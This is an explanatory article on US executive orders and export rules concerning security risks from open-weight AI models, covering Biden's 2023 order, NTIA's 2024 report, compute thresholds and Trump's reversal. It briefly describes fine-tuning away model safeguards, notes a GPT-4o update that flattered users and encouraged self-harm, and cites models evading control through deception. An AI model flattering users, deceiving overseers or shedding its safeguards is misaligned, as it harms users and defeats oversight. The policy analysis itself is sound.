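# US executive orders on security risks from open-weight AI models

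## Open-weight models and what an executive order can do

An open-weight AI model is one whose trained parameters, called weights, anyone can download, run and alter. Well-known examples are DeepSeek-R1, from the Chinese company DeepSeek, and gpt-oss, from OpenAI. A closed model stays on its developer's computers, and other people can use it only through a website or a programming interface. Researchers and officials worry that open-weight models could help people carry out cyberattacks or make biological weapons. US presidents have addressed AI security in several executive orders, which are signed directives to federal agencies. Joe Biden signed one in 2023 that called for a report on open weights, and Donald Trump signed another in June 2026 on AI and cybersecurity. Such orders can do only so much, because nobody can take back a file that thousands of people have copied, and because the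 law limits a president's power over private companies.

### Weights and degrees of openness

To run a language model, a computer turns a question into numbers and combines them with billions of other numbers, called weights, to produce an answer. NTIA, a Commerce Department agency, explains in the July 2024 report that Biden's order called for that the weights hold what a model has learned from its training examples, and so determine how it behaves. Running a model also takes software and a description of its architecture, but the weights are the expensive part. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani et al., 2024) estimates that training Meta's Llama 2 models would have cost around $6 million at the cloud prices of the time, which someone who downloads the weights doesn't have to pay.

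Openness comes in degrees. Kapoor and colleagues define a model as open if its weights are widely available, even if the developer keeps the training data and code private and the licence forbids some uses. For a model to be fully open source, the developer must also release the code and either the training data or a detailed account of it, on terms that let anyone use and change the whole system. Few developers do this, and many models that people call open source are only open-weight. Developers can also choose something in between, such as giving the weights only to vetted researchers, or releasing a model in stages and watching for problems before widening access. The weights matter most for security because once they are public, the developer no longer has exclusive control of the model, even if everything else stays private.

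### What a release permits

Anyone with the file and enough hardware can run an open-weight model with no connection to its developer. This benefits organizations such as hospitals and banks, which can keep their records in-house, but it also means that the developer can't see by default how people use the model. A downloaded model may run on a user's own machine, on rented cloud computers, or at a hosting provider, which is a company that runs the model and sells access to it. A hosting provider knows which model it is serving, so the developer can ask it to watch for abuse, but there is no provider to ask when someone runs the model on a private machine.

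Users can also change the model, usually by fine-tuning it, which means training it further on a new and much smaller set of examples. Fine-tuning can improve a model's grasp of a language that the original training covered badly, but it can also undo the training that developers use before release to make the model refuse harmful requests. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026), drawing on work by the UK AI Security Institute, reports that removing safeguards takes a few dozen training examples and a matter of minutes. Filters that screen questions and answers from outside the model are even easier to defeat, because the user can leave them switched off. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien et al., 2026) reports that people have already fine-tuned thousands of open text models specifically to disable their safeguards. Many users lack the skill or motive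 to do this, as the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) points out. However, one competent person can remove a model's safeguards and post the modified version for everyone else.

Closed models share some of this weakness. Several developers sell fine-tuning as a service, and researchers have used OpenAI's service to remove safeguards from GPT-3.5 Turbo. *The Open-Weight Paradox* concludes that restricting open weights does not address the deeper problem. The GPT-3.5 Turbo example shows that closed models are not safe by default, but not that they are as exposed as open ones, because a company that runs a fine-tuning service can inspect the data customers submit, close accounts, or shut the service down.

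Open-weight and closed models differ most sharply when something goes wrong after release. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a closed model, and outside testers found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI went back to the previous version. Casper and colleagues observe that the company cannot do this with its open-weight model gpt-oss-120b, which people were downloading more than three million times a month from the model-sharing site Hugging Face. OpenAI could publish a corrected version, but it could not make anyone install it, and the old copies would still work. Removing a model from one site also does not stop people from sharing it elsewhere. The French company Mistral released its Mixtral 8x7B model over BitTorrent, a file-sharing system with no central operator to receive a takedown request.

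The largest models need data-centre hardware, so NTIA expects legal tools such as takedown requests to work better against them than against small models that fit on a laptop. Copies of the large models would still exist, but fewer people could use them. Some safeguards may also last longer than refusals. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) proposes filtering dangerous material out of the training data, so that the model never learns it and fine-tuning has little to restore. This has worked for knowledge relevant to biological weapons in some experiments, though another team that tried a version of it on gpt-oss found it ineffective. Filtering looks harder for hacking, where attackers and defenders need much the same knowledge. Casper and colleagues think that enough fine-tuning on enough data can undo any safeguard, and that the realistic aim is to make doing so burdensome.

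### Marginal risk

None of this shows that a particular release is dangerous. A model that can explain how to grow a pathogen adds little risk if a library book has the same explanation. Researchers use the term "marginal risk" for the harm a release makes possible beyond what people could already do with other tools.

Suppose a program has ten undiscovered security flaws, and attackers would find six with existing free tools but eight with a newly released open model. The marginal risk is the two extra flaws. If attackers could also have found eight with an easily accessible closed model, the open release adds no risk over closed models. Now suppose the program's maintainers run the open model first and fix five of the ten flaws. Attackers who find eight in every ten will then find about four of the remaining five, fewer than the six they would have found without the release. If the maintainers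 are slow, attackers will still find eight. The risk therefore depends on how fast defenders act as well as on what the model can do.

Kapoor and colleagues proposed this test for open models in 2024, building on an earlier policy brief that *Towards a Framework for Openness in Foundation Models* (2024) summarises. In their six-step version, the analyst names the threat and who would carry it out, describes the risk that exists without open models, describes existing defences, gives evidence of the added risk, assesses how easily new defences could counter that added risk, and states what remains uncertain. They applied the steps to seven earlier studies of misuse and judged six incomplete, though they noted that an incomplete study can still be right.

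"On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models", a paper from February 2024, applied its own risk framework to two uses of open models. It rated the marginal risk, meaning the risk added beyond existing technology, as low for automated discovery of software flaws, partly because defenders could use the same models. It rated the marginal risk as considerable for faked sexual images of real people, since anyone could fine-tune an open image model on a specific victim and run it on a phone. The low rating assumed that defenders would keep better access to the best tools and that better models would not give attackers the advantage. Both assumptions need checking again with each generation of models.

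NTIA adopted the idea and made it stricter. In its report, a risk counts as marginal only if it is greater than the risk from closed models, greater than the risk from other technology and smaller AI models, and greater than the risk from open models already in circulation. The agency applied the same test to benefits. The third comparison makes sense because nobody can withdraw the older models. But each release raises the baseline for the next, so if the test is applied mechanically, a long series of small increases in risk could each pass and still add up to a large one. NTIA seems to have seen this problem, as it warned that the test does not make it wise to distribute an unsafe model merely because equally unsafe ones exist.

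Most research uses models that are already public, so NTIA expected that evidence strong enough to justify restricting a model might arrive only after its release. More than two years later, *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) still finds that most evaluations do not systematically compare a model with existing tools. It adds that a comparison on release day cannot show how people will later change the model by fine-tuning it. The margin between a model and existing tools also keeps shifting, because open models follow closed ones closely. The *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) put the lag at less than a year and shrinking.

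### The form and force of an executive order

Presidents have issued executive orders since George Washington, though neither the Constitution nor any statute defines them. According to *Executive Orders* (Richards, 2021), a Congressional Research Service guide, an order has legal force only if it rests on a power that the Constitution gives the president or that Congress has delegated. The constitutional powers are strongest in military and foreign affairs. Harry Truman, for example, relied on his authority as commander in chief to desegregate the armed forces. Orders on domestic matters nearly always need a statute. In April 2020, Trump used the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets presidents direct industry for national defence, for an order meant to keep meat plants running during the pandemic.

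Most executive orders follow a common pattern. The American Bar Association's *What Is an Executive Order?* describes an opening in which the president claims the authority to act, often in a stock phrase about the Constitution and laws of the United States. A section on purpose or policy follows. Any definitions establish which companies or models the order covers. The order then assigns tasks, each with a responsible official and often a deadline. In the June 2026 order, for example, Trump gave the Committee on National Security Systems, an interagency body, 30 days for a task on cyber defence (Federal Register, 2026). The general provisions at the end vary little between orders. They typically require agencies to act within existing law and available funds, and state that the order creates no rights enforceable against the government.

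A draft executive order usually goes through the Office of Management and Budget, interested agencies and the Justice Department before the president signs it, often in three or more rounds of review. John F. Kennedy set out the formal procedure in a 1962 order, but a president can skip it without consequence. Even a fully reviewed draft is not binding until the president signs it.

Agencies must carry out a lawful executive order because their officials work under the president. But a 1957 House committee study, which Richards quotes, held that a president "has no power or authority over individual citizens and their rights" except where the Constitution or a statute grants it. This is the main limit on orders about open-weight models. A president can tell the Commerce Department to test a model or tell agencies not to use one, but needs a law that covers the case to stop a company in California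 from uploading its weights. Possible laws include the Defense Production Act, which Biden used in 2023 to demand reports from developers; the export control statutes; and the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, which applies to foreign transactions but has exceptions for information. A president can also influence companies indirectly through government purchasing, since they want federal contracts, but this power is limited too. In 1996 a federal appeals court struck down an order by Bill Clinton that barred contracts with employers who permanently replaced striking workers.

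Presidents and agencies have other instruments, and the choice affects how long a policy takes and how long it lasts.

| Instrument | Who makes it | Usual steps | Whom it binds | What can end it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Executive order | President | Agency and legal review, signature, publication in the Federal Register if it has general legal effect | Agencies; private people only through a granted power | A new order, a court, or in most cases Congress |
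| Presidential memorandum | President | Often legal review; publication only if the president finds general legal effect | The same as an order | The same as an order |
| Agency rule | An agency with power from Congress | Proposal, public comment, final text, normally at least 30 days before it takes effect | Anyone the underlying statute lets the agency regulate | A new rule, a court, or Congress |
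| Act of Congress | Congress, with the president's signature or over a veto | Votes in both houses | Everyone within its terms | A later act or a court |

Executive orders and memoranda differ mostly in name. The Justice Department's view is that a directive's legal effect depends on its substance, not its heading. Orders differ more from rules. The Administrative Procedure Act requires notice and public comment for most rules, but the Supreme Court held in 1992 that the president is not an "agency" under that law. *Can a President Amend Regulations by Executive Order?* (Congressional Research Service, 2018) explains that an agency carrying out the president's instructions generally must still follow it. If an order tells the Commerce Department to regulate developers, the regulation may take many months after the order is signed. Challengers then usually sue the officials who enforce the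 policy, not the president.

### Revocation

An executive order stays in force after the president who signed it leaves office, until a court strikes it down or somebody revokes it. A new president can revoke it with another order on the first day, without asking Congress. Some policies have been revoked and reinstated over many years. George H. W. Bush required federal contractors to post notices telling workers that they need not join a union; Clinton revoked the order in 1993, George W. Bush reinstated the requirement in 2001, and Barack Obama revoked it again in 2009. Congress can also cancel an order that rests on power it delegated to the president, or refuse to fund it, but the president can veto the bill, and one study found that Congress had modified fewer than 4% of orders. Congress can make an order last by writing its terms into a statute, as it did with a set of sanctions on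 Russia.

Revoking an executive order does not automatically revoke the rules agencies have already issued under it. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Can a New Administration Undo a Previous Administration's Regulations?*, a new administration's options depend on how far a rule has progressed. A new president can stop an unfinished rule immediately. If a rule has been issued but is not yet in effect, the new administration can try to postpone it, as in 2017, when Trump's chief of staff told agencies to delay such rules for 60 days (Congressional Research Service, 2025). A final rule stands until the agency repeals it through the same notice-and-comment process, a court sets it aside, or Congress passes a resolution of disapproval, which also bars the agency from later issuing a substantially similar rule. Trump has resisted the slow notice-and-comment process. In April 2025,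 he issued a memorandum on rescinding regulations, which PubKGroup's *Rescission of Regulations Without Notice and Comment* describes as a departure from the usual process.

If a president lifts a restriction on open-weight models and a developer publishes a model's weights the next month, a later president can easily restore the restriction but cannot retrieve the model. A restriction that proves needless delays a model's release and forfeits the benefits in the meantime, but a later president can still allow the release.

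### The three categories of presidential power

Courts judge whether a president had the power to act at all with a framework from the Supreme Court of the United States' *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer* (1952). During the Korean War, Truman ordered his commerce secretary to take over most of the country's steel mills to head off the effects of a strike. The steel companies sued and won. No statute authorised the seizure, and Congress had considered and rejected that method of settling labour disputes five years earlier. Justice Robert Jackson agreed with the result in a separate opinion, and later courts have relied on his reasoning more than on the majority's. He sorted presidential action by its relation to what Congress has done:

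- **With authorisation from Congress.** The president's authority is at its greatest, because it combines his own powers with everything Congress can delegate. An order that demands information from developers under a statute allowing such demands would belong here.
- **Where Congress is silent.** The president has only his independent powers, in what Jackson called a "zone of twilight" where the two branches may share authority. The outcome tends to turn on circumstances, including whether Congress has long tolerated similar actions.
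- **Against the will of Congress.** Power is at its "lowest ebb", and the president wins only if the Constitution puts the matter beyond Congress's control. Truman's seizure fell here, and so would an order blocking a release that a statute expressly protects.

The Court has since said that real cases fall along a spectrum between these points. Judges also tend to give presidents more room on foreign affairs and national security than on domestic business, which would probably make an order against a foreign developer's model easier to defend than the same order against an American one. A president's action can be unconstitutional even when Congress has authorised it. In 1998 the Court struck down a veto power that Congress had expressly given the president, because the Constitution did not allow it. Even if a clear statute authorised an order against publishing weights, the order would still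 have to survive a challenge under the First Amendment's protection of speech.

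## Biden's 2023 order and the 2025 export rule on model weights

Joe Biden signed Executive Order 14110 on October 30, 2023. The order covers subjects ranging from visas to watermarks, and only a few of its 36 pages in the Federal Register concern the security of powerful models. Biden defined a class of models of concern, told the Commerce Department to require their developers to report to the government, and asked for a study of models with public weights. He did not prohibit anyone from publishing weights. In his last week in office, the Commerce Department issued a separate rule restricting exports of some model weights, but it did not apply to published weights. Donald Trump revoked the order on his first day back in office. His administration dropped the export rule in May 2025, just as companies were due to start complying.

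### Which models the order covered

Biden's term for the models that worried him was "dual-use foundation model". The definition is in section 3(k) of the order, in the Federal Register's *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2023), and a model had to meet every part of it:

- The developer trained it on broad data. A model that learned only from chest X-rays would not count.
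- Its training "generally uses self-supervision". In self-supervision a model learns by predicting missing parts of its training data, such as the next word of a sentence, so nobody has to label the right answers.
- It has at least tens of billions of parameters, or weights.
- People can apply it across a wide range of contexts.
- It performs at a high level on tasks that pose a serious risk to security, national economic security, or public health or safety, or someone could easily modify it so that it does.

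The order gives three examples of such tasks. A model might make it substantially easier for non-experts to produce or use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. It might automatically find and exploit software flaws across many targets, or evade human control through deception. The order introduces these examples with "such as", so other dangerous tasks could also count.

The phrase about easy modification matters most for open weights, because it covers what a model could become as well as what it can do on release. Suppose a developer has a model that could help an amateur grow a pathogen, and trains it further to refuse such requests. The released version does badly on tests of dangerous biology because it refuses to answer, but it still meets the definition if someone could easily undo the refusals. With an open-weight model, a few dozen training examples can be enough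 to do that. Under Biden's order, a model also met the definition even if users received it with technical safeguards against misuse, so adding a filter did not exempt a model, whether its weights were open or closed.

The order does not define "easily". Removing a model's refusals is easy on any reading. The word is harder to apply to a model whose developer filtered dangerous material out of the training data. Restoring that knowledge could take a lot of data and money, or little of either if somebody publishes a good data set. An agency applying the definition would have had to decide how much effort still counted as easy.

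The size requirement is the weakest part. NTIA, which carried out Biden's study of open weights, treated "tens of billions" as a floor of 10 billion parameters. Its report *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights* (2024) explains the problem with any such floor. Meta's Llama 3 8B, with 8 billion parameters, is too small to qualify, yet it beats the older Llama 2 70B, which is large enough, on a number of benchmarks. People also use open models far below 10 billion parameters to generate sexual images of children, or of adults without their consent.

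### The duty to report

Biden used the Defense Production Act to require reports from AI developers. In section 4.2 of his order, he gave the secretary of commerce 90 days to impose this requirement on any company that was developing a potential dual-use foundation model or showed an intent to do so. The companies had to report their current and planned training runs and the security around them, who owned and held the model weights and how they protected those weights, and the results of red-team tests, in which people attack a model to find out what harm it can do.

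The National Institute of Standards and Technology, a Commerce Department agency, had 270 days to write guidance for those tests. Until it did, companies had to report any tests they had run on biological weapons, on finding and exploiting software flaws, on using software to influence real or virtual events, and on a model's ability to copy itself.

The order gave open-weight and closed developers the same duties. A company that planned to publish its weights had to report, but it did not need permission, and the order set no waiting period after the report. Some of the questions made little sense for open weights, since a company cannot protect weights it has already published. The reports on planned training were probably more useful, since they could give the government months to ask for tests before a release.

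Anyone who acquired, built or held a very large computing cluster also had to report its location and computing power. Biden told the commerce secretary to propose regulations requiring American cloud companies to report any foreign customer who rented their machines to train a large model that could be useful for cyberattacks. He relied on the International Emergency Economic Powers Act and a national emergency over cyberattacks declared in 2015 for this. The cloud reports were the part of the order aimed most directly at foreign developers, but they would not have covered a Chinese company that trained its models in its own data centres.

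### Thresholds and a worked example

A company can't be sure before training whether its model will be good at something dangerous, but it knows roughly how much computing it will use, and Biden made that the interim test. Until the commerce secretary set other technical conditions, the duty applied to any model trained with more than 10^26 operations (individual arithmetic steps, such as a multiplication). For models trained mainly on biological sequence data, such as DNA, the threshold was 10^23, a thousandth as much.

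Researchers estimate the computing behind a language model with a rule of thumb:

operations ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

A token is a piece of text, often a word or part of one. Processing a token takes about two operations per parameter, one multiplication and one addition. Working out how to adjust each parameter afterwards takes about four more operations.

Meta published Llama 3.1 405B in July 2024. It has 405 billion parameters, and Meta trained it on about 15.6 trillion tokens:

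6 × (4.05 × 10^11) × (1.56 × 10^13) ≈ 3.8 × 10^25

This is 38% of the threshold, so Meta had nothing to report for this model, although it was one of the largest open-weight models of its time. Meta could have trained it on about 41 trillion tokens, more than two and a half times as many as it used, before crossing the threshold.

The same formula works roughly for the biological threshold. A model with 7 billion parameters would reach 10^23 operations after training on about 2.4 trillion tokens of sequence data. But NTIA pointed out that some biological design tools have only hundreds of millions of parameters. One with 500 million would need about 33 trillion tokens to reach the threshold, so small specialist tools were likely to stay below it however capable they were. The threshold also doesn't quite match the order's definition of a dual-use foundation model. It applied to "any model",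 but a biological model with 7 billion parameters is too small to meet that definition.

The threshold for a computing cluster was a theoretical maximum of 10^20 operations per second, in a single data centre with network links faster than 100 gigabits per second. At that speed, a cluster would take a million seconds, or about 11.6 days, to perform 10^26 operations. Real training runs are much slower than the theoretical maximum, so they would take a few weeks.

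Computing power is a better measure than size. Meta trained Llama 2 70B on about 2 trillion tokens and Llama 3 8B on about 15 trillion, which gives roughly 8.4 × 10^23 operations for the first and 7.2 × 10^23 for the second. The older model has almost nine times as many parameters but used only slightly more computing power, and the newer model is still better. NTIA accepted operation counts as a rough first filter for deciding which models deserve a closer look. It expected any fixed threshold to go out of date as training methods improve, and it wanted the government to weigh other factors too, including the confidentiality of the training data, how many people use a model, and how it performs on specific tasks.

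Open weights pose a further problem because anyone who downloads them can modify the model. Fine-tuning Llama 3.1 405B on 10 million tokens to remove its refusals or improve its hacking would take about 2.4 × 10^19 operations by the same formula, less than a millionth of what Meta used to train it. The definition took account of easy modification, but the threshold was based on training compute, which such fine-tuning barely increases.

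### The study of open weights

In his 2023 order, Biden left open whether the government should restrict open-weight models. He wrote in section 4.6 that publishing the weights of a dual-use foundation model could bring "substantial benefits to innovation, but also substantial security risks", and gave the Commerce Department 270 days to consult the public and report back. The consultation had to cover the risk that people would fine-tune such models or remove their safeguards, the benefits to research, including AI safety research, and the voluntary, regulatory and international measures that might manage both. In a separate part of the order, he asked the Department of Homeland Security whether the government should regulate the "publication" of models that might help people make weapons.

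NTIA ran the consultation. It published a request for comment in February 2024, received 332 replies, held two public events, and released its report on July 30.

NTIA found that no model of the time, open or closed, gave people more help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons than they could already get from the internet. It added that information may not be the main obstacle, because producing the agent also takes equipment and skill. NTIA was more concerned about future models, especially those trained on confidential or carefully selected weapons-related data and those much better at reasoning in several steps, since they might piece together information that no search engine would. It also treated biological design tools as a separate concern. Unlike chatbots, which mostly repeat what somebody has already written, these tools can produce something new.

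NTIA's evidence on cyberattacks was more mixed. It reported that Llama 2 may have helped attackers download other people's login details, and thought the clearest near-term risk was more convincing phishing. But attackers already had capable free tools such as Metasploit, a package for testing and breaking into systems, and might not bother to rebuild their methods around a language model. Open models also help defenders. A company can run one on its sensitive logs without sending them to anyone, and researchers have fine-tuned others to detect intrusions.

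NTIA also considered who can do research. It noted that Meta expected to have 350,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips by the end of 2024, while leading universities had hundreds. Academics can't train a frontier model with so few chips, but they can study one whose weights someone else has published. NTIA doubted that open weights would do much to reduce the largest companies' dominance in the most advanced models, because those companies would still have most of the chips and specialists.

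### The decision against restrictions

NTIA considered three policies: restricting the release of weights, monitoring the risks while building the capacity to act, and leaving openness alone or promoting it. It chose monitoring and recommended no restrictions for the time being. It found too little evidence to show either that restrictions were warranted or that they never would be. Readers tended to remember the first finding; Public Knowledge, an advocacy group, summarised the report on the day it came out as finding too little evidence to justify restrictions. NTIA itself, in its fact sheet, presented its recommendations as support for making powerful models widely available.

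Supporters of restrictions argue that limits on weights would make it harder for criminals and hostile states to adapt a strong model. The case is clearest for models trained on biological data, where a fairly narrow rule might seriously hinder someone trying to build a weapon. Restrictions could also stop rival countries from building on American work for free.

Their best point against NTIA is that NTIA itself warned that proof of danger might come only after a release. A government that waits for proof is then likely to act only after a dangerous model is out. NTIA replied that a ban would cut off much of the research that produces the evidence, because outsiders can't examine weights they don't have. Both points seem right, though they support opposite policies. NTIA's solution was to test the best closed models as a preview of open models, which tend to match them within months or years.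 This works only if the government can get access to the closed models and acts quickly on what it finds.

NTIA also reported a longer list of objections from opponents of restrictions. They argued that restrictions would keep advanced models from independent researchers, including those looking for bias and safety flaws. Investment and talent might move to countries with looser rules. If other countries kept publishing comparable models, American developers would lose their position and the risks would remain. Some commenters argued that the First Amendment protects the publication of weights, as some courts have held it does for open-source software.

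NTIA acknowledged that monitoring would require money and staff across many agencies, that reporting duties burden small companies most, and that compulsory disclosure could expose trade secrets. Even so, the approach was popular with groups that support open models. Prem Trivedi, policy director of the Open Technology Institute, welcomed it in New America's *NTIA’s Report Rightly Recognizes Open Foundation Models’ Importance* (2024), crediting the report with recognising open models' benefits to public safety, competition and research.

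### The monitoring cycle

NTIA proposed that the government collect evidence, compare it with thresholds set in advance, and act when the evidence crosses one and the added risks substantially outweigh the added benefits. For each risk, officials would keep a file listing one or more warning signs, a threshold for each sign, and possible responses.

NTIA wanted agencies to collect evidence by funding research, running their own tests and encouraging audits of models, or requiring audits where they had the legal power. It also wanted criteria for deciding which models should be tested before anyone publishes their weights. This went further than Biden's order, which required companies to report test results but did not tie those results to a release.

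To evaluate the evidence, officials would track what NTIA called the "policymaking runway", the time between a closed model gaining an ability and open models catching up. If a closed model gained a dangerous ability in January and open models were about nine months behind, the government would have until roughly October to decide, which is little time for an agency that must propose a rule and take comments on it.

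The responses ranged from a complete ban on releasing a model to milder steps, such as allowing access only through a hosted service. NTIA thought such restrictions should require significant evidence of risk. In many cases, it expected other measures to work better, such as controls on dangerous materials or stronger phishing filters.

An appendix uses a grid to show how officials might respond to one risk, that a model lets more people make a weapon. They would ask how much expertise a person still needs with the model's help, and how hard the materials are to get. NTIA offered the grid to illustrate the method and did not propose these particular thresholds. In the version below, "models" means restricting the weights of certain open models and access to certain closed ones, "materials" means restricting the physical ingredients, and "fine-tuning" means security controls on the services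 that let customers fine-tune closed models.

| Where a person can get the materials | Average adult | Hobbyist or bachelor's degree | Master's degree | Doctorate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Local shop or internet search | Models, materials or fine-tuning | Models, materials or fine-tuning | Models, materials or fine-tuning | Materials or fine-tuning |
| Specialist supplier, no legal restrictions | Models, materials or fine-tuning | Models, materials or fine-tuning | Models or materials | Materials |
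| Specialist supplier, light regulation | Models, materials or fine-tuning | Models, materials or fine-tuning | Models or materials | Do nothing |
| Specialist supplier, heavy regulation | Models | Models | Do nothing | Do nothing |

Restricting models is an option in 11 of the 16 squares, but the only option in two. In those two, the law already controls the materials tightly, so little remains to restrict except the model. Restricting models is never an option in the doctorate column, presumably because someone with that training needs the model least.

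NTIA said the federal government did not have the capacity to monitor many of these risks or respond to them. A large part of its recommendation was to build that capacity, but Biden had less than six months left in office.

### The revocation and the Defense Production Act

Trump revoked Executive Order 14110 on January 20, 2025, along with other Biden orders. He did so in section 2(ggg) of Executive Order 14148, according to the notes in Counsel Stack's *15 U.S.C. · Chapter 119*. In a second order that month, which the Federal Register (2025) printed on January 31, Trump told his advisers to review all policies, regulations and other actions that agencies had taken under Biden's order. He issued his own policy on open weights later that year.

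The reporting duty ended with the order because no regulation required the reports. The Commerce Department had proposed a rule in September 2024 that would have required them every quarter, but it had not finalized the rule when Biden left office.

Revoking the order did not change the Defense Production Act, but Congress must periodically renew most of the act and has recently done so for short periods. Congress let the September 30, 2025 deadline pass, then renewed the act in November until January 30, 2026, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act* (2025). In December 2025, it extended the date to September 30, 2026, according to a February 2026 update of the report.

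A stopgap funding law most recently extended the Defense Production Act. GovConWire's *New CR Blocks New Defense Production Starts* reports that the president signed the law, which funds the government until December 11, 2026, in early September. The August draft in the Senate Appropriations Committee's *Authorizing Extensions* (2026) also moves the act's expiry to December 11, and the text the House later took up, in the Congressional Record, has a division with the same title. In October, after the old deadline, Trump invoked the act to raise oil production, as *Trump Invokes Defense Production Act to Boost Oil Production* (Jeyaretnam, 2026) reported. The act therefore appears to be in force in early December 2026, but it will expire within days unless Congress extends it again.

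The Defense Production Act's power to demand information, in section 4555 of title 50 of the US Code, can expire. The Congressional Research Service lists only sections 4514, 4557, 4558 and 4565 as exempt from expiration. If the act lapsed, a president could not use it to reinstate Biden's reporting requirement until Congress renewed the act.

The Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026) describes a pending House bill that would renew the Defense Production Act for longer, until September 30, 2031. The House Financial Services Committee approved the bill 41–0 in April, but by mid-August nobody had introduced a matching bill in the Senate. The bill would let the president put government contracts ahead of other work only in declared emergencies and disasters. That power is in Title I of the act, while the power to demand information is in Title VII, so the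 limit would not obviously affect reports from AI developers.

A president could therefore order the same reports again while the act is in force. The Congressional Research Service describes the act as a statute for prioritising federal contracts, financing production, and arranging voluntary agreements with industry. None of these, however, is an obvious basis for forbidding a company to publish model weights.

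### The AI Diffusion Rule

On January 13, 2025, a week before Biden left office, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security announced its Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion, usually called the AI Diffusion Rule. Companies need a licence from the bureau to send certain goods, software and technical information abroad. The rule tightened the controls on advanced chips, changed a programme for approved foreign data centres, and added a control on the weights of the most advanced closed models, as the law firm Kelley Drye's *Commerce Department Publishes Artificial Intelligence “Diffusion” Rulemaking* explains. *The Parting Blow*, by the law firm ArentFox Schiff, called the control on weights the first export control on AI models and noted that many in the American technology industry had warned against the rule.

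Controls on chips and on weights support each other. Limits on chips make it harder for a rival country to train a powerful model, but they achieve less if that country can obtain the weights of a model someone else has trained. The weights of a large model fit on a few hard drives, and running the model takes far less computing than training it.

The bureau issued the document as an interim final rule, which takes legal effect before the agency has finished collecting comments. It took effect on January 13, but companies did not have to comply until May 15, the day comments were due, according to Faegre Drinker's *U.S. Department of Commerce Issues Interim Final Rule* (2025). The bureau gave companies a full year to comply with a few provisions.

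The bureau set its threshold for controlling model weights at 10^26 training operations, the same figure above which Biden's order had required developers to file reports. Under the rule, a company needed a licence to send the weights of a model above that threshold abroad, unless an exception applied. The abstract in the Federal Register describes the control as covering "certain advanced closed-weight dual-use AI models". It did not apply to open weights, however much computing was used to train them.

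The bureau did not intend to control closed weights less powerful than the best open-weight model, because a foreign buyer who can't get a closed model gains just as much by downloading a better open one for free. In January 2025 the threshold was well above the open models whose training figures were public. Llama 3.1 405B was trained with 3.8 × 10^25 operations, less than 40% of the threshold.

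Under this arrangement, each stronger open release, American or foreign, weakened the case for controlling closed models of similar ability. If a Chinese developer published a model better than some American closed ones, the bureau would have had little reason to keep restricting exports of the weaker American models. The control could only protect an existing lead over open models, and the Commerce Department had no means of stopping foreign developers from catching up.

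### The "published" exclusion

Open weights were exempt partly because the Export Administration Regulations, which the bureau enforces, have long excluded most unclassified technology and software that is "published". Information counts as published once its owner has made it available to the public without restrictions on its further dissemination. A book in a public library and a file on a website that anyone can visit both qualify.

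The rule restricted some private transfers of model weights but not their publication, which is riskier when measured by how many people end up with the file. An American company with a closed model above the 10^26 threshold could have needed a licence to send the weights to a single customer in another country. It needed no licence to post the same weights on Hugging Face, because the regulations did not apply to published weights.

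The exclusion makes more sense for ordinary information. Once a technical paper is in every university library, requiring a licence to send a copy to France achieves nothing and burdens scientists who have done no harm. But the exclusion also covers first publication, when the information is not yet in circulation and a restriction could still have some effect. That difference may not matter much for a paper, but it is decisive for a model that was expensive to train and that only one company has.

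Licence terms may also affect whether open weights count as published and so fall within the exclusion. Several developers release weights on terms that forbid certain uses, and a few also limit who may redistribute the model. A ban on using a model for fraud does not restrict redistribution, so the weights probably still count as published. A licence that limited copying would be harder to fit within the exclusion.

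The exclusion is in the Commerce Department's own regulations, so the department can change it by rule, and it has made exceptions before. Some encryption source code remains subject to the regulations even after publication, as do computer files for making certain gun parts. A president could control open weights most directly by ordering the department to add model weights to those exceptions. Such an order would invite a First Amendment challenge, because the department would be requiring a licence to publish.

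### The export rule since May 2025

When Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025, the AI Diffusion Rule stayed in place because the Commerce Department had issued it as a regulation under the export control laws. It remained for nearly four months while companies prepared for the deadline.

In May, shortly before that deadline, the bureau announced that it was rescinding the rule. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits*, it told its enforcement officials not to enforce the upcoming requirements, and promised a formal notice in the Federal Register and a replacement rule later. Such an announcement relieves companies of the practical burden, but removing the rule's text from the Code of Federal Regulations requires the formal notice.

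The licence requirement for closed weights therefore never applied in practice. Developers of open-weight models lost no protection when the bureau abandoned the rule, because their exemption came from the "published" exclusion, which predated the rule.

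## Trump's support for open weights and the unsigned measures against Chinese models

Donald Trump's administration has supported open-weight models since 2025 in its published policy, which consists of two executive orders and the AI Action Plan of July 2025. Officials have also repeatedly discussed restricting Chinese open-weight models in private. Most of what the public knows about these proposals comes from anonymous sources who spoke to reporters, and Trump had signed none of the proposals by early December 2026. The firmest step against Chinese developers so far is a Commerce Department rule of November 2026, which limits their access to advanced chips but leaves Americans free to download their models.

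### Executive Order 14179 and the AI Action Plan

Three days after revoking Biden's order, Trump signed Executive Order 14179. *Removing Barriers to American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (Federal Register, 2025) makes it US policy to "sustain and enhance America's global AI dominance". The order required Trump's science, AI and national security advisers to review Biden-era actions and identify any that hindered this policy. Agencies then had to suspend, revise or rescind those actions where the law allowed, and grant whatever exemptions they could in the meantime. The order does not mention open weights or replace Biden's reporting requirement.

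Trump also gave the same advisers 180 days to write an action plan. The *2025 AI Action Plan*, published on July 23, 2025, gives several reasons to support open models: startups can use them without depending on one supplier, businesses and agencies can run them on data too sensitive to send to an outside company, and academics often need the weights to do rigorous experiments. It adds that open models could become global standards in some areas of business and research, and that the United States should want those standards to be American.

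The Action Plan calls the choice between an open and a closed release "fundamentally up to the developer". NTIA had also recommended no restrictions in 2024, but only until evidence justified them. The Action Plan doesn't include such a condition. It recommends that officials encourage a financial market for computing power, so that a startup could buy time on a large cluster without a long contract, and widen researchers' access to private computing and models. It also recommends that NTIA help small and medium-sized businesses adopt open models.

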